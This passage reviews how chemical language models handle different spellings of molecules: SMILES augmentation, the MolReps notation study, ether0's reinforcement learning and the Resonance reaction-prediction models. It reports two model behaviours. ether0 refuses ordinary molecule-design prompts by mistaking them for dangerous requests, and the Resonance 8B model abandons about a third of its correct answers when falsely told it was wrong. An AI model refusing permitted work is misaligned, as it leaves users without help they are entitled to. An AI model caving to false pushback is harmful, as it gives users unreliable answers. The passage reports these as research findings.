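The oldest remedy is to train a model on many SMILES spellings of each molecule. *Synergy Effect between Convolutional Neural Networks and the Multiplicity of SMILES* (2018) credits the idea to Bjerrum's *SMILES Enumeration as Data Augmentation for Neural Network Modeling of Molecules* (2017). Bjerrum trained small neural networks to predict how strongly a compound blocks a particular enzyme. One network saw only the canonical string of each of 602 molecules, and the other saw about 130 spellings of each. The table shows how well their predictions fitted the measurements, where 1 is a perfect fit.

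| Network trained on | Training molecules, canonical | Training molecules, rewritten | New molecules, canonical | New molecules, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical strings | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Many spellings | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The first network did badly on rewritten strings even for molecules it had trained on, so it had learned more about the strings than about the molecules. Practice on many spellings closed the gap and also improved predictions from canonical strings. Averaging the second network's predictions over all spellings of a molecule raised the fit on new molecules to 0.68. Bjerrum warns that these figures are probably a little too high, because the same 71 test molecules guided the choice of network settings. Still, the missing-practice explanation predicts this result.

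The method also helps networks that generate molecules. In *Randomized SMILES strings improve the quality of molecular generative models*, Arús-Pous, Johansson and colleagues (2019) trained networks on a million molecules from a database of 975 million, then sampled two billion strings from each. The best network trained on canonical strings produced 72.8% of the database, and the best one trained on randomised strings produced 83.0%. An ideal network would have reached 87%. With only 1,000 training molecules, the figures were 14.5% for canonical strings and 34.1% for randomised ones.

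Training on randomised strings normally used new spellings of the molecules on every pass through the data. When the spellings stayed the same, the million-molecule figure was 78.2%, so about half of the gain didn't depend on writing the same molecule in several ways. Dropping the canonical rules may have helped by itself, because they can give similar molecules very different strings.

Researchers still use the method. *Data Fusion and Contrastive Alignment for Unconstrained IR Molecular Structure Elucidation* (2026) describes a model that works out structures from infrared spectra, whose developers settled on six spellings per molecule. But extra spellings add no new molecules to the training data. In *What to randomize matters* (2026), a generator trained on randomised SMILES for 1,000 molecules reproduced 97.0% of them. A generator trained on randomised strings in SAFE, a notation that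 writes a molecule as linked fragments, reproduced 50.7% and produced almost twice as many molecules that were both new and clearly different from the training set.

*Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?* found much less benefit from training on varied spellings than Bjerrum did. The researchers took a language model's internal vectors for 1,000 molecules, each written in two spellings, and trained a separate program to tell the original spelling from the rewritten one. If the vectors depended only on the molecule, the program could do no better than guess. It did much better, and training the language model on varied spellings hardly changed this.

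The two results probably differ because the training tasks did. Bjerrum's network had to give the same measured value for every spelling of a compound, so training directly penalised any dependence on spelling. The later models learned by filling in hidden pieces of strings, which carries no such penalty. For some of the property tests, the researchers got much of the benefit of this training by using English Wikipedia articles instead of molecules, so an improvement from training on chemical strings doesn't always mean that a model has learned more chemistry.

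Another option is to train models specifically to read molecular structure. Jang and colleagues did this with tasks such as matching parts of molecular graphs, for which software can compute exact answers, and report that the models became better at understanding structure.

### Ten notations and 200 molecules

In *MolReps*, Deng and Morris (2026) extended the practice to ten notations: canonical SMILES, SELFIES and DeepSMILES, a randomised version of each, InChI, IUPAC names, CML and drawings. They used six templates to write 48 questions about each of 200 molecules, and trained two small Qwen3 models. The table gives accuracy on new questions about molecules the models had seen in training. The last row is for the model that accepts images, and the others are for the text-only model.

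| Task | Questions per molecule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate between canonical SMILES, SELFIES, DeepSMILES and InChI | 12 | 0% | 68.2% |
| Translate an IUPAC name into each of those four | 4 | 0% | 37.6% |
| Translate CML into each of those four | 4 | 0% | 56.9% |
| Turn a randomised string into the standard one in the same notation | 6 | 30.8% | 80.8% |
| Turn a randomised string into a standard one in another notation | 18 | 0% | 88.6% |
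| Turn a drawing into each of the four | 4 | 1.3% | 26.1% |

These gains may be weaker support for the missing-practice explanation than they seem, because the researchers had divided the 9,600 questions at random. Nearly every molecule in the test had therefore also appeared in training, in other pairs of notations. So the researchers wrote 960 more questions about 20 new molecules. The text-only model's results on its text questions differed greatly between the two sets.

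| | Familiar molecules, before and after | New molecules, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Right molecule | 4.0% → 75.1% | 3.9% → 3.1% |
| Valid string | 20.2% → 90.7% | 20.4% → 58.1% |
| Average similarity to the right molecule | 0.06 → 0.81 | 0.06 → 0.22 |

The model had learned to write more plausible strings in each notation and to recall which strings belonged to the 200 molecules, but it had not learned to translate between notations. The image model showed the same pattern. Its score rose from 7.1% to 73.1% on familiar molecules and fell from 6.4% to 2.3% on new ones.

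The text-only model's small drop on new molecules is within the margin of error, and its original 3.9% may not have involved any translation. Deng and Morris check whether an answer represents the right molecule, not whether it is the canonical string, so a model asked to turn a randomised SMILES string into canonical SMILES gets full credit for copying it unchanged. On familiar molecules, this was the only text task on which the untrained model got anything right.

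This is close to what the pattern-learning explanation predicts, and Deng and Morris conclude that the learned behaviour is largely specific to the molecules. However, 200 molecules may be too few to teach anything more general. After training on Yan and colleagues' far larger set of translations, even GPT-2 converted nearly half of the test names into correct SMILES strings.

Accuracy also depended on the direction of conversion. Averaged over the two trained models, it was 100% from canonical SMILES to InChI but 19.1% from InChI to canonical SMILES. Deng and Morris suggest that InChI may be easier to write than to read. The training set offers another explanation. The models were worst at reading InChI, names and CML. These were the text notations with no randomised versions in the training set, so the models had fewer similar inputs to learn from.

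The trained models' average score on Raja and colleagues' benchmark, which covers other tasks, was 27.8% higher in relative terms than the original models' average. Deng and Morris caution that several of those tasks use molecules from the same source as the training data, and that the training may have helped in ways other than improving the models' understanding of notation.

Other remedies are also limited. The divergence penalty made GPT-2 more consistent but hardly more accurate, and Saadi and Wang's method for linking strings to stored facts needs a separate adapter for each drug.

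### Reinforcement learning with ether0

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, took nearly the opposite approach. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes how FutureHouse trained its model ether0, starting from Mistral Small 24B, on 640,730 problems. These covered 375 tasks, from predicting reactions to choosing the molecule with a certain smell. The molecules were all in one notation, SMILES, except in a task that asked the model to convert IUPAC names.

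Most of the training was reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and a program scores each answer, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The training procedure then compares each score with the others in the group:

```
advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation
```

If one answer in four is right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6, so training makes the first more likely and the others less likely. If all four answers are wrong or all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Such groups could make up 90% of a training batch.

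A model that never succeeds can't start learning by reinforcement, so the researchers first trained ether0 on 14,021 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, including those with wrong answers. They then trained seven specialist models by reinforcement learning, used the specialists' correct answers to train a single model, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning on all the tasks.

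Narayanan and colleagues report that ether0 beat the general models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and four human contractors on tasks that required writing a molecule or reaction. It predicted 70% of reaction products correctly after about 46,000 training examples. Molecular Transformer, a specialised program trained on nearly 480,000 reactions, predicted 64.1% correctly. The count for ether0 excludes the data used to train Mistral, the model it was built on, before the chemistry training began.

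The researchers used another model to reword some of the questions so that ether0 wouldn't depend on their phrasing, but they made no similar effort to vary the notation. They expected the model to struggle outside its training tasks. Besides doing worse than the original Mistral on Raja and colleagues' benchmark, it gave no valid predictions about where a reaction would occur in *Atom-anchored LLMs speak Chemistry* (2025). In *MolRGen* (2026), it refused at least once on 983 of 1,000 prompts, often because it mistook ordinary design tasks for requests to make something dangerous. These failures show that the training was narrow, but refusals and badly formed answers are little evidence of how well the model reads a molecule.

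### Three stages of training on reactions

A more recent project shows what each stage of such training contributes. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained two models, called Resonance, on forward reaction prediction. They used about 50,000 reactions from US patents, of which they kept 5,000 for testing. The training had three stages:

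1. A teacher, the large open-weight Chinese model Kimi K3, sees each of 40,000 reactions together with its product and writes a short explanation. The student trains on the explanation and the product.
2. The student attempts every training reaction eight times and trains on its own correct answers.
3. The student attempts every reaction sixteen times. The researchers pair a correct answer with the incorrect one whose product is most similar to the right product, and training makes the correct answer more likely relative to the other.

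| After | Resonance-8B | Resonance-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Stage 1: the teacher's explanations | 31.0% | 79.0% |
| Stage 2: its own correct answers | 38.9% | 79.3% |
| Stage 3: pairs of answers | 42.8% | 79.6% |

The smaller model started as Qwen3-8B, which couldn't do the task at all. Adding solved examples to its prompt raised its accuracy to at most 2%, and over half of its valid answers just repeated the starting material.

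The larger model, built on the newer Qwen3.8-27B, learned from the same explanations and then did much better than Kimi K3 itself, which scored 57.4% without special training. Part of its gain came from learning to be brief. Before training, it finished its reasoning within the length limit for only 41% of the reactions, but 54% of the answers it finished were right. It already knew a good deal of the chemistry, so its original failures can fairly be described as a lack of practice with the task. That description doesn't fit the smaller model. Aneesh and colleagues conclude that its prior knowledge limited how much it could learn from the explanations.

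### Reactions with missing reagents

The researchers also gave the test to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without solved examples or training on the dataset. Opus 5 scored 78.7% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.0%. Skill at predicting reactions explains little of the gap.

The dataset doesn't record solvents, catalysts or conditions, and it often leaves out the substance that drives a reaction. The prompts for 450 of the 457 reductions listed no reagents, as if the borohydride question had given only the ketone. In 440 of its 445 wrong answers on reductions, GPT-6 Astra returned a molecule from the prompt unchanged, which amounts to predicting no reaction, as many chemists would. Oxidations have the same problem, as do deprotections, which remove a temporary protecting group from a molecule. The last column, calculated from the published results for each reaction type, leaves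 out all three types.

| Model | All reactions | Reductions | Without reductions, oxidations and deprotections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 2.6% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.0% | 2.6% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.7% | 41.1% | 83% |
| Resonance-8B | 42.8% | 43.8% | 39% |
| Resonance-27B | 79.6% | 65.4% | 82% |

On the remaining 3,664 reactions, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 are level. Opus 5 leads overall because it usually proposes a reaction even when no reagent is listed. The Resonance models learned to do this from the training data, so some of their improvement is knowledge of how this dataset records reactions. This also explains why the 8B model beat its teacher by 41 points on reductions but trailed it badly elsewhere.

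### Why self-training sharpened existing answers

In stages 2 and 3, the 8B model learned from its own answers. To find out what it gained, the researchers sampled nine answers to each test reaction after stage 1 and again after stage 3.

| | After stage 1 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 28.7% | 41.6% |
| Most common of nine answers right | 46.1% | 54.0% |
| At least one of nine answers right | 63.8% | 67.9% |

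The accuracy of the first answer rose by 12.9 points, but the share of reactions the model could solve in nine tries rose by only 4.1. Taking the most common of nine answers after stage 1 worked better than taking a single answer after stage 3. Self-training therefore mostly made the model more reliable at giving answers it could already find.

The method makes this likely, since a reaction contributes to either stage only if the model gets it right at least once. After stage 1, the 8B model had failed all eight attempts at 48% of the training reactions. It almost never solved reactions that form a heterocycle, a ring containing an atom other than carbon, and self-training didn't help. The 27B model got 42.7% of these right after stage 1. It gained little from self-training because 86% of its attempts at the training reactions were already correct.

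### Giving up right answers under pushback

After the 8B model had answered, the researchers told it that its answer was incorrect, whether or not this was true. Compared with a neutral request to review the answer, this lowered accuracy by 3.7 points after stage 1, 4.1 after stage 2 and 9.2 after stage 3. The final model began with 41.6% of its answers right. When told it was wrong, it abandoned 32.3% of its right answers and corrected 6.4% of its wrong ones. After the neutral request, the figures were 3.6% and 1.8%:

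```
told it was wrong = 41.6 × (1 − 0.323) + 58.4 × 0.064 ≈ 32%
neutral review    = 41.6 × (1 − 0.036) + 58.4 × 0.018 ≈ 41%
```

Few of the model's training examples showed it how to check its work. Only 11% of the teacher's explanations contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", while the original Qwen3-8B used such phrases in every answer. In the second turn, the model also received its previous answer without the reasoning behind it. Aneesh and colleagues hypothesize that the model lacks a sense of when and how to revise. They didn't repeat the test on the 27B model.

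This weakness is separate from notation sensitivity, although in both cases an answer changes while the chemistry stays the same. Being told that an answer is wrong is new evidence, even if the claim is false, and a careful person might reconsider because of it. A different spelling of the same molecule provides no new evidence. A model could stick to its answers under any amount of pressure and still answer differently from a molecule's SMILES string than from its name, or it could be consistent across notations and give in as soon as it is challenged.

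Aneesh and colleagues converted every molecule to canonical SMILES, so their results can't show whether Resonance is sensitive to notation. When the final 8B model answered the same questions again from scratch, with the same SMILES and no feedback, 25.1% of its right answers became wrong. Researchers who asked each question only once in each notation would count all such changes as notation sensitivity. They could avoid this by giving Resonance-27B the 5,000 test reactions in both canonical and randomised SMILES, with several attempts at each version.

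### Converting every input to one notation

Chemists who use these models don't have to wait for better training. A program such as RDKit can convert any valid SMILES string to canonical form before the model sees it, and OPSIN can do the same for most systematic names by way of SMILES. If c is the conversion, and x and y are two strings for the same molecule, then:

```
c(x) = c(y), so the model receives the same input for x and y
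```

The answers must then agree, apart from random variation between attempts. Raja and colleagues advise choosing the notation by task, and the program can convert to whichever one suits. It can also turn a MolJSON answer back into SMILES. *SAT* (2026) has a similar aim but works inside the tokeniser. It tests whether 20 ways of writing a molecule, including 18 random atom orders, produce the same sequence of tokens.

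Converting trivial names requires a database, and conversion can't fix an ambiguous or mistaken input. The developer also has to pick a program whose canonical strings suit the model. The model will still make errors when writing notation, unless it can answer in an easier one. But for a company that screens compounds from its own files, conversion would remove most of the trouble with randomised strings.

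Whether the model understands the notation would remain an open question, because the program, rather than the model, would recognise that the two strings represent one molecule. Conversion could even hide a weakness. In the shortest-path questions of *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, converting the randomised strings back to canonical ones would have let o3-mini use position in the string as a shortcut for judging distance again, raising its score without making it any better at tracing bonds.

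Much simpler software is also consistent in this way. A molecular fingerprint is a list of numbers that records which small clusters of atoms a molecule contains, and it is the same for every SMILES spelling of that molecule. In *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?*, a standard statistical method that used fingerprints and calculated properties beat the chemical language models on nearly all of 64 datasets. Few people would say that this method understands molecules, even though its answers are consistent.
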